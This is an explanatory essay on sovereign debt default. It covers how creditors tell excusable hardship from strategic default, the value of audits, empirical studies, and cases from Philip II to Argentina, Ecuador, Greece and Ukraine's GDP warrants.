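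Suppose an unstable government has a 10 per cent chance each year of being replaced by a stable one, and a stable government has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by an unstable one. In the long run, a stable government is in power two-thirds of the time. If lenders require at least an even chance that the government is stable, they will wait nine years after a default before lending again. If both kinds of change were twice as likely, they would wait four years. The length of the exclusion depends on how quickly governments change, whereas in the simpler reputation models it is largely arbitrary.

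A stable government that inherits a default may not have to wait, because it can repay part of the old debt as a sign of good faith. Suppose renewed credit is worth 40 to a stable government and only 15 to an unstable one, including what the unstable one could gain by defaulting again. Only the stable government would then gain by paying 20, so lenders who see that payment can safely lend.

In *Default, Settlement, and Signalling* (1994), Cole, Dow and English found that lending had almost always resumed after some kind of partial repayment. Defaulters returned to the market soon after settling, though how long they had been excluded before that varied. This is what the model predicts, but lenders want some of their money back whether or not they learn anything about the government from the payment.

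Amador and Phelan (2018), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, study a slower process of building trust. The government in their model is either a trustworthy type that can never default or an optimizing type that can default whenever it likes. The optimizing type borrows exactly as the trustworthy type would, so lenders can identify it only when it defaults, which it does at a random moment. After a default the country can borrow again at once, but at a high interest rate. For as long as it keeps paying, its reputation and debt grow and its interest rate falls, so the most indebted countries in the model pay the lowest interest. If it goes long enough without defaulting, lenders become certain that it is trustworthy.

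For this to be an equilibrium, the optimizing government must be willing both to default now and to wait. It is willing to wait because lenders keep sending it more money than it pays them, and it defaults before that flow can reverse. Lenders cannot tell the two types of government apart, yet they break even overall, so in the model the trustworthy governments that come later make up the lenders' losses.

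A government can also lose the trust of people other than its lenders. *Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe, 1997) gives the example of Peru under Alan García. After becoming president in 1985, he limited foreign debt payments to 10 per cent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. The press questioned his respect for property rights in general, and capital flight accelerated. If distrust spreads like this, a government that falsely pleads hardship risks losing more than its access to loans, so a smaller chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

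None of these models includes honest hardship. Their trustworthy governments do not default, and so a default settles the question of type. Once droughts can happen, lenders have to weigh probabilities. Suppose that 80 per cent of governments are honest and plead hardship only in a drought, one year in five, while the rest plead every year. After one plea, the chance that a government is honest falls from 80 per cent to 44 per cent:

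(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.44

After a second plea the next year, it falls to 14 per cent, so an honest government that suffers two droughts in a row will look very much like a dishonest one.

A debtor government also cannot easily prove hardship by making a costly payment. Such a payment can separate patient governments from impatient ones, but a government lying about a drought has a full treasury and can pay more easily than one in a real drought. To prove hardship, a debtor needs to do something that is harder for a liar than for an honest government. Opening the treasury's accounts to creditors would qualify, because it exposes a liar and does an honest government relatively little harm, but creditors would then be relying on verification again.

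### What a check is worth

A simplified example shows how much depends on how well creditors can check a claim of hardship. A debtor can save 50 by falsely pleading hardship, and it suffers real hardship in one year out of five. Its relationship with its creditors is worth 200 to it, and they can do nothing worse than end that relationship. In this example, a dollar is worth the same in good and bad years.

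Without checks, creditors cannot treat false pleas differently from honest ones. To deter the false ones, they have to end the relationship after some pleas, chosen at random. A false plea gains the debtor 50, so the probability of losing the 200 must be at least 0.25:

0.25 × 200 = 50

The debtor now has no reason to lie, but it still honestly pleads hardship one year in five, and a quarter of those pleas end the relationship, a loss of 200. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.25 × 200, or 10 a year. That is 50 for each honest plea, the same as the relief it receives, so the relief has no net monetary value. A real debtor would still want it, but only because an extra dollar matters more to it in a drought.

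Now suppose that creditors audit a quarter of all pleas, that each audit costs 4, and that audits are always right. Creditors end the relationship only if they catch a lie. A false plea carries the same 0.25 risk of losing 200, so it is no more tempting than before. An honest debtor always passes, so the only expense is the audits, which cost 0.2 × 0.25 × 4, or 0.2 a year.

Suppose instead that audits catch every liar but wrongly condemn one honest debtor in ten. An honest plea now has a 2.5 per cent chance of ending the relationship, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.025 × 200, or 1 a year. The audits add 0.2, bringing the total to 1.2, so the mistakes cost five times as much as the audits.

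| Arrangement | Honest pleas that end the relationship | Expected loss from ended relationships, per year | Cost of audits, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 25% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Accurate audits of a quarter of pleas | 0% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Audits that condemn one honest debtor in ten | 2.5% | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

More generally, let d be the share of liars that an audit catches and f the share of honest debtors that it wrongly condemns. Creditors then have to audit at least 50/(200d) of all pleas, and the honest debtor's expected loss from wrongful condemnation is:

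50 × f/d for each plea

If f equals d, creditors condemn honest debtors as often as liars, and the loss is 50, the same as without checks. The value of the relationship does not appear in the formula because a heavier penalty lets creditors audit less often but makes each mistake more harmful, and the two effects cancel out. To protect honest debtors, creditors have to make audits more accurate. In the example, halving the rate of wrongful condemnation from 10 to 5 per cent saves 10 per audit, so it would be worth paying up to 14 for the more accurate audit, compared with 4 for the current one.

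So far the relationship has been valued at 200 under every arrangement, but good checks would make it worth more because the debtor would be less likely to lose it by mistake. Suppose it is worth 200 without checks, at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The debtor's net benefit is then 10 a year, since 10/0.05 is 200, and its benefit before the expected loss of 10 is 20 a year. Accurate audits preserve nearly all of the 20, which makes the relationship worth almost 400. With more to lose, the debtor can resist a larger temptation, and creditors can excuse a larger shortfall.

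If the yearly benefit stays at 20, the most they can excuse without tempting the debtor to lie is as follows:

- Without checks, they can excuse 80. At that level every plea has to end the relationship, which is therefore worth 20/(0.05 + 0.2).
- With audits of every plea that wrongly condemn one honest debtor in ten, they can excuse about 274, or (20 − 0.8)/(0.05 + 0.02). The 0.8 is the yearly cost of the audits.
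- With accurate audits of every plea, they can excuse 384, or (20 − 0.8)/0.05.

Other limits, such as the size of the debt, might apply well before these figures are reached, but better verification permits more relief. Anyone drafting a claim should therefore budget for verification from the start, as part of the cost of offering relief.

The wording of the claim matters for the same reason. If a contract excuses "severe hardship" without defining it, whoever judges the plea will excuse more liars and condemn more honest debtors. Suppose the judge catches only 60 per cent of liars and condemns 30 per cent of honest debtors. An honest plea then costs the debtor 25 on average, half of the intended relief, and creditors must investigate about 42 per cent of pleas instead of 25 per cent. A debtor that intends to plead honestly therefore has as much reason as its creditors to want a precise definition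 and an accurate check.

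## How creditors have told hardship from opportunism

If lenders insure states against bad times, as Grossman and Van Huyck suppose, states should default mainly when times are bad, and creditors should be gentler with a state in trouble than with one that could have paid. Economists have tested both predictions against the historical record. They could not observe hardship directly, so each study uses a substitute, such as a fall in output or a reliance on aid.

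### Whether defaults come in bad times

Tomz and Wright (2007), in *Do Countries Default in “Bad Times”?*, compared defaults with economic output from 1820 to 2004. They counted both missed payments and debt exchanges on worse terms, but only for debts that national governments owed to private foreign creditors. They had output figures for 169 defaults. They fitted a smooth trend to each country's output and called a year good if output was above the trend and bad if it was below.

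Defaults were only slightly more common in bad years. About 62 per cent of them began when output was below trend, while output was below trend in 47 per cent of the years in which borrowing countries were not in default. The average default began with output only about 1.6 per cent below trend. The correlation between output and default was −0.08, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Deep slumps made more difference. When output was more than 7 per cent below trend, 4.3 per cent of countries began a default that year, compared with 2.3 per cent when it was more than 7 per cent above.

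Chile's history shows how loose the link between slumps and default can be. It defaulted in 1931 and 1983, during slumps that took output 15 to 25 per cent below trend. But it kept paying in 1921, when output was more than 20 per cent below trend, and it defaulted in 1880, when output was more than 10 per cent above.

These findings fit poorly with the idea of tacit insurance. Orvania's lenders expect a smaller payment in every drought, whereas most real governments kept paying through their slumps and some defaulted in booms. Tomz and Wright note that standard models, in which default gives a country partial insurance, predict a much closer link between output and default than the historical record shows. They conclude that the record contains both excusable and opportunistic defaults. A default alone therefore gives creditors little reason to assume that the country's economy is in a slump.

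Part of the mismatch may come from measuring hardship by output. A war can drain the treasury without reducing national income, and Chile was fighting Peru and Bolivia when it defaulted in 1880. A default also damages the debtor's own economy, so a government may default only when hardship is severe. That could explain why so many mild slumps passed without a default, though it does not explain the defaults in booms.

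Tomz and Wright's results may also depend on how they drew the trend. Their method uses output in later years to set the trend for earlier ones. If output keeps falling after a default, the trend bends downwards early, and the year of the default looks better in hindsight than it did at the time. Argentina's output was only 3 per cent below trend when it defaulted in 1982, but 20 per cent below by 1990. In *Do countries default in bad times?*, Panizza (2025) used a method proposed by the econometrician James Hamilton, which compares output with a forecast based on its own past, and got results closer to what the standard models predict. This method is also closer to what creditors could have known, since they had to judge each default without seeing later years.

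Changes in output do less to explain how long defaults last. Tomz and Wright found that output was above trend in nearly 44 per cent of the years that countries spent in default, and that more than half of all defaults ended in bad times. If lenders were simply insuring countries against slumps, payments should have recovered along with output. Many countries remained in default through a recovery, although creditors who held out for better terms may have been partly responsible.

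### Whether creditors treat the two kinds differently

A researcher comparing how creditors treat excusable and strategic defaults has to classify the defaults without looking at how creditors treated them. If a default counted as excusable because creditors had been lenient, it would be true by definition that creditors treat excusable defaults leniently.

In *Sovereign Debt Disputes*, Enderlein, Müller and Trebesch (2008) sorted debt crises since 1980 by how governments behaved. They used more than 20,000 pages of financial press, policy reports and books to answer nine yes-or-no questions about payments and negotiations in each crisis. Each "yes" adds a point to an index of coerciveness. The index runs from 0, for a government that settles with its creditors without missing a payment, to 9, for the most aggressive behavior.

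The index records what the government did, not how creditors responded, so it avoids the most obvious circularity. But it does not measure hardship. A government that runs out of cash and misses payments may gain points, while one with a full treasury can score 0 if it negotiates a reduction politely. Politics also affects the score. Enderlein and colleagues found that, once in default, democracies treated foreign creditors more aggressively than other governments, and attributed this to pressure from voters.

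*The Output Costs of Hard and Soft Sovereign Default* (Trebesch and Zabel, 2017) separates "hard" defaults from "soft" ones by how coercively governments treated their creditors and by the size of the haircut. Output fell much further after hard defaults. This may be because aggressive governments are punished more heavily, but a deeper slump could also lead to a harder default, since the government may need a larger haircut and have less patience with its creditors. A hard default is therefore not necessarily strategic, and a deep enough disaster could excuse a very large haircut.

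Müller and Uhrig-Homburg (2015), in *Drivers of Sovereign Recovery Risk*, tried to sort 102 restructurings into excusable and strategic defaults. They reasoned that a country in real distress can get concessional loans, which governments and development banks make on easier terms than the market offers, partly for humanitarian reasons. They called a default excusable if such loans made up more than 21 per cent of the country's foreign debt in the year before the restructuring, and strategic otherwise.

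Their model's median predicted haircut was 51 per cent for the excusable group and 28 per cent for the strategic group. Default does more harm to a country with well-developed banks and credit markets, so such a country should be keener to settle. Müller and Uhrig-Homburg used the strength of creditors' legal rights as a sign of financial development. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure lowered the predicted haircut by 14 percentage points in the strategic group but made no significant difference in the excusable group. This is consistent with the idea that the threat of harm cannot make a government pay money it does not have.

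The labels are open to question, however. Concessional loans go mainly to poor countries, so the study may largely be comparing poor debtors with richer ones. The cut-off of 21 per cent is the sample's median, so half of the defaults count as strategic whatever the governments' motives were. The reasoning may also be circular, because many of the countries had been in default for years when the study measured their concessional debt. Donors may have been responding to the same signs of distress as private creditors, or to a judgement that creditors had already made, in which case the two groups' agreement would not prove that they were right.

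Edwards (2015), in *Sovereign Default, Debt Restructuring, and Recovery Rates*, tested more directly whether bad luck earns a country more relief. He examined 180 restructurings between 1978 and 2010 and checked whether any of four shocks had struck the debtor in the preceding six years:

- a war, civil conflict, coup or attempted coup
- a fall in GDP of at least 8 per cent
- a fall of at least 15 per cent in the terms of trade, which are the prices of a country's exports relative to those of its imports
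- a currency crisis with a devaluation of at least 20 per cent

In his main regressions, each additional shock was associated with a haircut about 4 to 7 percentage points larger, after controlling for the size of the debt, world interest rates and other factors. War and civil conflict had the strongest effect of the shocks, while a currency crisis alone had no significant effect. Being among the world's poorest countries added 23 to 42 points to the haircut.

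Haircuts were also about 40 points larger when aid agencies or international lenders helped pay for the restructuring. Once Edwards allowed for this, shocks and poverty had smaller effects. He suggests that the agencies' decision to help reflected their view of whether the country deserved relief. Private creditors may therefore have relied partly on the agencies' judgement. But Edwards acknowledges that the agencies might have made their help conditional on a large haircut.

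Edwards's measure of bad luck has its own circularity. The average restructuring took about six years, so the six-year window usually includes the default and its aftermath. If a default causes a recession or a run on the currency, the damage counts in the index as an excuse for the haircut. Terms of trade are less affected, because most debtor countries have little influence over world prices.

Creditors can also show what they think of a default by how soon they lend again. *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* (Tomz and Wright, 2013) cites a study by Dias, Richmond and Wang that found countries regained access to credit faster after excusable defaults. But Müller and Uhrig-Homburg point out that Cruces and Trebesch, who compiled the haircut data, found higher borrowing costs after larger haircuts. If severe shocks lead to larger haircuts and creditors fully excuse the resulting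 defaults, those haircuts should not make later loans more expensive. Creditors seem to make only partial allowance for hardship, and each way of measuring it has a serious flaw.

### Philip II and the silver fleet

Philip II of Spain stopped payments to his bankers four times between 1557 and 1596, yet bankers kept lending to him. Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Risk Sharing with the Monarch* (2015) shows that hundreds of his surviving loan contracts made the amount or date of repayment depend on events both sides could check, such as the arrival of the silver fleets from the Americas. If a fleet was late, the bankers knew it too, and the contract already specified what would happen.

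Drelichman and Voth see the four defaults as responses to bad events that the contracts had not covered, so Philip and his bankers had to negotiate relief afterwards. Lending resumed after each settlement, which suggests that the bankers did not take the defaults as proof of bad faith. But Tomz and Wright note that the Castilian crown, like nearly all the defaulters of the nineteenth century, could not borrow while it was in default. The bankers may also have resumed lending without forgiving Philip, because a high enough interest rate could make the loans profitable even if they expected him to cheat occasionally.

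### Argentina and the size of the excuse

When Argentina began negotiating with its creditors in 2003, they could see that the country had suffered badly. Unemployment had passed 20 per cent and the peso had lost two-thirds of its value. The two sides disagreed over how much relief this justified. In September 2003 the government proposed cutting the face value of the debt by about 75 per cent. Creditors refused, but the revised offer of June 2004 still implied a loss of about 75 per cent in present value.

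Edwards estimated the haircut that a country in Argentina's position would usually have obtained. Across 20 versions of his model, the predictions ranged from 36 to 60 per cent and averaged 47 per cent. The actual haircut was 74.8 per cent, after he deducted a small amount for the GDP warrants that creditors received. Only 25 of the 180 restructurings brought larger losses, nearly all of them in very poor countries or countries that had been at war.

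Argentina had suffered two of Edwards's four shocks, the collapse in output and the currency crisis. Its terms of trade had fallen by only 9 per cent, well within their normal range. Argentina was not a poor country, and the debt it restructured, though very large in dollars, was not large enough relative to its economy to explain the haircut. By comparison, the model predicted an average haircut of 26.9 per cent for Chile's restructurings between 1984 and 1990, close to the actual 27.3 per cent. Uruguay's small haircut in 2003 was also in line with the model.

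On Edwards's figures, the Argentine crisis excused a haircut of about 47 per cent, and the remaining 28 percentage points would count as repudiation in Grossman and Van Huyck's sense. The government maintained that its people's hardship justified the whole reduction.

The 47 per cent reflects what was usual in earlier settlements, which may have been too harsh or too generous, so it does not establish what was fair. The index also treats the devaluation of January 2002 as an excuse, although it came two weeks after the default. Leaving it out would lower the predicted haircut and make Argentina's actual haircut look even more excessive. Edwards discloses that his account of the default draws partly on a report prepared for a law firm, White & Case.

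Holders of 76 per cent of the bonds accepted Argentina's offer by the deadline in February 2005, compared with an average of 96 per cent across seventeen exchanges between 1999 and 2010. The low figure suggests that many creditors thought the terms unjustified, but creditors also had other reasons to accept or refuse. Argentina had passed a law against improving the offer later, which put pressure on them to accept. Some of those who refused were funds that had bought the defaulted bonds cheaply and hoped to win more in court.

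### Ecuador, which did not plead hardship

Ecuador's refusal to pay in 2008 is one of the clearest cases of strategic default on record. The government had the money for the interest payment it withheld that December. President Rafael Correa cited an official commission's finding that the bonds were illegitimate, rather than claiming that the country was too poor to pay. He could have tried to plead hardship, because the price of oil, Ecuador's main export, had collapsed in the previous months.

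Creditors could see that the oil price had fallen, but they could also see that Ecuador's government had chosen not to pay. They easily recognised the default as strategic but found it much harder to do anything about it. In 2009 Ecuador bought back most of the bonds for about 35 cents on the dollar. The haircut in Edwards's data was 67.7 per cent, compared with an average of 37 per cent across all 180 restructurings. Ecuador sold bonds on the international market again in 2014.

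A large haircut can mean that creditors have excused a country in severe hardship, as the theory of excusable default predicts. It can also mean that the debtor has refused to pay more and creditors cannot force it to. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from haircuts alone without an independent measure of hardship.

### Greece and two models of the same crisis

Greece had a very large debt when the 2008 financial crisis pushed its economy into recession, and its creditors had been relying on false figures. In October 2009 a new government announced that that year's budget deficit would be about 12.5 per cent of GDP, although the previous government had reported a planned deficit of 3.7 per cent. Creditors now had evidence of both hardship and concealment.

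Daniel and Nam (2021), in *The Greek Debt Crisis*, asked which kind of default better explains what happened next. They built two models of a government that borrows to steady its country's consumption. In the strategic model, the government defaults whenever it is better off defaulting than paying. In the excusable model, it pays as much as it can, defaults only when it owes more than that, and is not punished for it. They fitted both models to the same four features of Greek data (the first four rows of the table) and fed in Greece's actual output over time. The interest spread is the gap between Greek and German ten-year bond rates.

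| | Greek data | Strategic model | Excusable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average debt, 2002–2008 (% of GDP) | 102 | 104 | 103 |
| Debt in early 2010 (% of trend GDP) | 111 | 90 | 111 |
| Interest spread, end of 2009 (percentage points) | 2.35 | 1.05 | 2.34 |
| Variability of consumption relative to output | 0.64 | 2.46 | 0.64 |
| Start of the crisis | Early 2010 | No crisis | Early 2010 |
| Haircut (%) | 59–65 | 100 (assumed) | 53 (average) |

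The models differ mainly in what lenders expect to recover. In the strategic model, lenders get nothing after a default, so they raise interest rates sharply as output falls. Borrowing becomes so expensive that the government cuts its debt and avoids a crisis. In the excusable model, lenders expect to recover whatever the government can pay, so they raise rates less. The government keeps borrowing to protect consumption, as Greece did, until its debt exceeds its ability to pay.

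The comparison favours the excusable model, but Daniel and Nam chose the country's ability to pay so that the model would match Greek debt and interest spreads just before the crisis. This makes the correct timing less surprising and the test weaker than it looks. The model also underestimates the average interest spread, at 0.12 percentage points compared with 0.61 in the data. It assumes that the government is committed to paying what it can, so it cannot be used to show that the Greek government was. It also leaves out the false statistics that affected what lenders believed. Daniel and Nam, like Collard and colleagues, use "excusable" to mean that a country cannot pay in full.

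In the excusable model, forgiving every genuine inability to pay is also dangerous because it gives a government approaching its limit a reason to borrow even more. The government will not have to repay the extra amount if it defaults, so debt in the model rises sharply just before the crisis.

The creditors' own view is harder to establish. Their loss in the 2012 restructuring was close to what other countries' creditors had accepted. Edwards puts it at 64 per cent, and his model predicts 63 per cent on average, even though Greece had suffered only one of his four shocks. However, Greece had changed its law so that a large majority of bondholders could bind the rest, and the official lenders financing the country wanted a deal. The bondholders' agreement is therefore poor evidence that they thought Greece blameless.

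### Waiting until the default looks unavoidable

If creditors punish strategic defaults more heavily, a government that expects to default has a reason to wait. An early default may look like a choice, but few people will doubt that a default was necessary after a deep recession, a bank run and a failed rescue. Borensztein and Panizza (2009), in *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, suggest that governments postpone defaults partly for this reason. Politicians also have a personal reason to delay, because after a default ruling parties tend to lose votes and finance ministers tend to lose their jobs.

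In *The Elusive Costs of Sovereign Defaults*, Levy Yeyati and Panizza (2011) used quarterly figures and found that output usually falls before a default and begins to recover soon after it. Annual figures can hide this pattern and make the default appear to have caused the whole slump. The finding fits the idea that governments wait too long to default, but does not prove it, because nobody can observe how the same economy would have done if it had defaulted earlier.

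Delaying a default can do a lot of damage. Argentina went through bank runs, riots and a freeze on deposits in 2001 before it stopped paying in December. Daniel and Nam date Greece's crisis to early 2010 and think the first official rescue loan, a few months later, probably postponed the default. The restructuring came two years after that. During a delay, savers move money abroad and firms put off investment. The government also repays some private creditors in full with money borrowed from official lenders, which leaves less for everyone else.

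Suppose Orvania's government can already tell that a drought is coming and that it won't be able to pay its debts in full. If it defaults now, there is a 40 per cent chance that its creditors will think it is cheating and end a relationship worth 200, an expected loss of 80. If it waits until everyone can see the dead crops, it avoids that risk, but another year of high interest rates and capital flight will cost its economy 50. Orvania will therefore wait, and the 50 will be wasted. It would be better off paying anything less than 50 for an inspection that convinced its creditors now.

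If governments put off defaulting until a slump is plain to see, some defaults will coincide with bad times because governments chose that timing. A strategic government can also wait for a recession before refusing to pay. Tomz and Wright found only a weak link between output and default, and part of that link may reflect when governments chose to default rather than their need for relief.

### The signs and how a government can stage them

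Creditors have mostly looked at the size of the shock, the government's efforts to pay, its openness with data and its conduct in talks.

A shock is hardest to fake when it comes from outside the country and leaves a public record. Philip's bankers could watch for the fleet, and anyone can look up the price of oil. A fall in GDP is less reliable evidence of hardship, because the debtor's statisticians usually measure it and its policies may have caused it. A government can bring about a devaluation even more easily. Edwards thinks devaluations are too common in developing countries for creditors to accept them as an excuse, but creditors have a second reason to reject them if the government controls the exchange rate.

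Fiscal effort is hard to fake if it means paying creditors. Austerity is easier to fake, for example by leaving suppliers' bills unpaid or moving spending to a state company whose accounts nobody checks. A government can also make itself look poor by spending its cash before the talks begin. Even honest effort is hard to interpret. Müller and Uhrig-Homburg found that countries that had devoted more of their income to debt payments in the year before a restructuring received smaller haircuts. They take such payments as a sign that a country can handle its debt. A government that strains to pay to prove its good faith may therefore convince creditors that it needs less relief. Unspent reserves are just as ambiguous. Argentina still had about $20 billion in reserves when it defaulted, which could suggest that it was able to pay more, but a country that spends all its reserves on creditors cannot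 pay for imports.

Openness with data is a better sign, but creditors may not know whether the accounts they see are accurate. Greece published figures regularly while it was understating its deficit. A government can also release only the accounts that support its claim of hardship. Creditors therefore learn most when someone outside the government chooses what to examine.

A debtor's conduct in talks is the easiest sign to fake. Uruguay completed its debt exchange in 63 days, while Argentina's took almost 1,300, and creditors thought better of Uruguay. But Uruguay's haircut was only about 10 per cent on Edwards's figures, and a debtor that asks for so little can more easily reach a friendly agreement. A government with money to spare can answer letters promptly and avoid threats, while one in real distress may denounce its foreign creditors because its voters expect it to.

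## Writing the contingency into the contract: GDP-linked bonds and similar terms

A government can stage most of the signs of hardship that creditors look for. A written trigger leaves less room for this because, before the loan is made, both sides choose one sign, agree how to measure it and set how much it reduces the payment. Orvania's bond could promise $115 million, or $65 million if rainfall at ten named weather stations totals less than 400 millimetres in the growing season. After such a drought, the government would lawfully pay $65 million without first enduring a ruinous year to convince its creditors.

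The trigger does not force Orvania to pay $115 million after a good harvest. It also covers only what its drafters foresaw. If locusts strip the fields in a wet year, Orvania owes the full amount and still has to plead hardship. Insurers call this mismatch between the measured event and the actual loss "basis risk". The mismatch can also give relief to a government that has lost nothing.

### Debt that rises and falls with output

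If a bond's payments follow national output, the government owes less when output falls, whether the cause is drought or locusts. The economist Robert Shiller proposed in *Macro Markets* (1993) that governments sell perpetual claims on national income. He argued that people can insure a house against fire, but no market lets them insure against a long decline in their country's income, which is a larger risk for most of them. He and Mark Kamstra later called such a claim a "trill", because it would pay one-trillionth of a country's GDP each year.

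Eduardo Borensztein and Paolo Mauro considered the idea from a finance ministry's perspective in *The Case for GDP-Indexed Bonds* (2004). A government with ordinary debt owes the same interest even when its tax revenue collapses, so it must cut spending or raise taxes during a slump, or let its debt climb until investors lose confidence. If interest rose and fell with GDP, the government would have more room in its budget in bad years and would pay more interest in good years. Borensztein and Mauro expected investors to accept these terms for a small premium. Growth rates in different countries are only loosely correlated, so an investor who held many countries' bonds would lose little when one country had a bad year.

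The effect on a government's debt follows from one formula, in which debt is a share of GDP and growth is nominal, meaning that it includes inflation:

debt next year = debt this year × (1 + return on the debt) / (1 + growth of GDP)

The formula assumes that the primary budget, which excludes interest, is balanced. Suppose debt starts at 100 per cent of GDP and ordinary bonds pay 4 per cent.

| Debt after one year (% of GDP) | GDP falls 5% | GDP grows 4% | GDP grows 8% |
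|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debt at 4% | 109.5 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Return equals GDP growth | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Return equals GDP growth, but never below zero | 105.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Return equals GDP growth plus 1 point | 101.1 | 101.0 | 100.9 |

In the slump, ordinary debt rises to 109.5 per cent of GDP (104/0.95), although the government has borrowed only to pay interest. To hold the ratio at 100, it would need to run a primary surplus of 9.5 per cent of GDP in the year when that is hardest. Debt that returns the growth rate stays at 100 per cent of GDP in every case. Its holders lose 5 per cent in the slump and earn 8 per cent in the boom, so they do as well as ordinary bondholders only if growth averages about 4 per cent. If growth averages 6 per cent, a contract that pays growth minus two points would cost the government the same on average as ordinary debt.

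### Choices in drafting the trigger

The drafter has to decide whether payments follow the level of output or its growth rate. A trill follows the level, so it pays little while output is low. A payment tied to one year's growth falls in the year of the slump but may be large as soon as recovery begins, when output is still far below its old level. The fully linked debt in the table also has a yearly return equal to growth, but it avoids this problem because each year's gain or loss stays in the principal, so the amount owed tracks the level of output. The case for using growth rates is that a level fixed in the contract goes out of date, and statisticians sometimes revise the whole level of GDP when they change their methods.

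A threshold is easy to read and ignores small fluctuations, but it can make a tiny difference in measurement worth a lot of money. In Orvania, one millimetre of rain could be worth $50 million. A smooth link, under which payments fall a little for each lost millimetre, gives both sides less reason to dispute small differences. But it requires more frequent calculation and adjusts payments even in years when nobody needs relief.

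Caps protect the debtor from very large payments in a boom, and floors protect the creditor in a slump, but both reduce the insurance the bond provides. With the floor in the table's third row, more than half of the rise in the debt ratio remains. Because a cap limits what creditors receive in a boom, they can afford to give less relief in a slump unless they charge more interest.

Reliable GDP figures take time, so contracts often base payments on output from a year or two earlier. A government may therefore owe a boom-year payment during a slump. Paying on early estimates and correcting later would shorten the delay but cause more disputes. Triggers that do not depend on national accounts, such as rainfall or wind speed, can work within weeks.

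Some terms only reduce what the debtor owes, and lenders charge for these through a higher fixed rate. Others, such as GDP warrants, only add to it. Warrants mostly appear in restructurings, where they compensate creditors for a haircut if the economy recovers, but they give the debtor no relief in a later slump. A two-sided term can carry a lower fixed rate than one that only reduces the debt, because creditors may gain as well as lose.

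Deferral is cheaper for creditors than forgiveness. If a state postpones a $10 million payment for two years at 7 per cent interest, its creditors later receive about $11.4 million and lose little or nothing in present value. This helps a government that is short of cash after a storm, but one whose income has fallen permanently still owes the whole debt and may owe more than before. Forgiveness insures the government against such a loss, so investors want payment for it. The World Bank's pandemic bonds of 2017 cut investors' principal when an outbreak passed set levels of deaths and spread. *Sovereign Debt Evolution* (Ho and Fontana, 2021) compares these bonds with disaster clauses.

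### Ukraine's GDP warrants

Ukraine restructured its bonds in 2015, after Russia had annexed Crimea and invaded the Donbas. For each $1,000 of old bonds, as Weil's *Ukraine's Sovereign Restructuring* (2015) explains, creditors received $800 of new bonds and $200 of GDP warrants. The warrants had no interest or principal of their own. They would pay once a year from 2021 to 2040, if two conditions held two years earlier: real GDP had grown by more than 3 per cent, and nominal GDP had exceeded $125.4 billion. The payment, as a share of GDP, was roughly:

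- 15 per cent of the growth between 3 and 4 per cent
- plus 40 per cent of any growth above 4 per cent

Growth of 6 per cent would therefore cost Ukraine 0.15 + 0.8, or 0.95 per cent of GDP. The contract capped payments at 1 per cent of GDP until 2025 and set no cap after that.

The two sides agreed on these terms because they had different expectations for Ukraine's recovery. In *Valuating the debt operation's value recovery instrument*, Alexander Paraschiy (2015), an analyst at the Kyiv brokerage Concorde Capital, retells an account of the talks from Ukraine's negotiator, Vitaliy Lisovenko. In this account, the investment firm Franklin Templeton refused on principle to accept a haircut but expected a strong recovery, so it asked for warrants in exchange, while the finance ministry thought recovery would be slow and the warrants would cost little. The deal was therefore closer to a bet on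 growth than to insurance.

Paraschiy also showed that the formula would pay holders more if growth was uneven. If Ukraine grew steadily at 3.5 per cent a year from 2021 to 2038, he calculated, the warrants would pay $3.5 billion in all. If growth averaged 3.5 per cent but twice stopped for a year and then caught up, they would pay $9.7 billion, and with three such cycles $12.5 billion. A two-year example shows why. Two years of 3.5 per cent growth would cost Ukraine a total of 0.15 per cent of GDP. A year of no growth followed by one of 7.1 per cent would bring output to the same level but cost 1.39 per cent, about nine times as much.

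A full-scale war produced a far larger version of this cycle. Ukraine's economy shrank by 28.8 per cent in 2022, according to the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Report on State Debt and State-Guaranteed Debt Management Results for 2025*. To regain its 2021 output over five years, it would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year. Under the uncapped formula, Ukraine would owe roughly 1.4 per cent of GDP for each of those years, even though its output would only be returning to its earlier level.

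The first problem was the delay between growth and payment. Ukraine's economy grew by 3.4 per cent in 2021, so a payment was due in May 2023, fifteen months into the invasion. Interfax (2025) reports that holders had agreed in August 2022 to postpone it to August 2024, with interest at 7.75 per cent, and to limit the 2025 payment to 0.5 per cent of GDP. Ukraine paid $70.5 million in August 2024 and then declared a moratorium on further payments, according to UBN's *Ukraine will restructure government derivatives tied to GDP growth rates* (2024).

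By then the economy had begun to rebound. It grew by 5.3 per cent in 2023, which gave holders a claim of $665 million, although output was still about a quarter below its 2021 level. Ukraine argued that this growth was a fragile recovery from a collapse, not a sign of prosperity. It offered to exchange the warrants for ordinary bonds, or to cancel the payments through 2028 in return for additional bonds, but talks failed in April 2025 (OMFIF, *Ukraine must find a solution to restructure GDP warrants*, 2025). Ukraine then missed the payment and defaulted on an instrument meant to require payments only in good times. Under the contract's trigger, a year of hardship counted as a boom, so the government still had to plead hardship.

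Holders settled in December 2025. In *Ukraine announces successful restructuring of GDP-linked warrants*, Ukraine's Ministry of Finance estimated that the warrants could have cost between $6 billion and $20 billion from 2025 to 2041, depending on the pace of reconstruction. Investors exchanged nearly all of their warrants, which had a face value of $2.6 billion, for $3.5 billion of ordinary bonds due in 2032, with interest rising from 4 to 7.25 per cent, according to The Financial Express' *Ukraine clinches deal to restructure $2.6 billion in toxic GDP warrants*. Consenting holders also received up to 7 cents in cash per dollar of warrants. More than 99 per cent of holders supported the deal, and Ukraine cancelled another $604 million of warrants it had already bought back.

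The ministry's debt report puts payments on the new bonds at $4.6 billion up to 2032 and counts the difference as a saving. That saving depends on strong growth, because under the warrants Ukraine would have owed nothing for 2025, when its economy grew by 1.8 per cent, and only about 0.03 per cent of GDP for 2024. The new bonds remove the risk of a huge bill in a recovery, but Ukraine must make fixed payments on them even if the war drags on and growth stays low.

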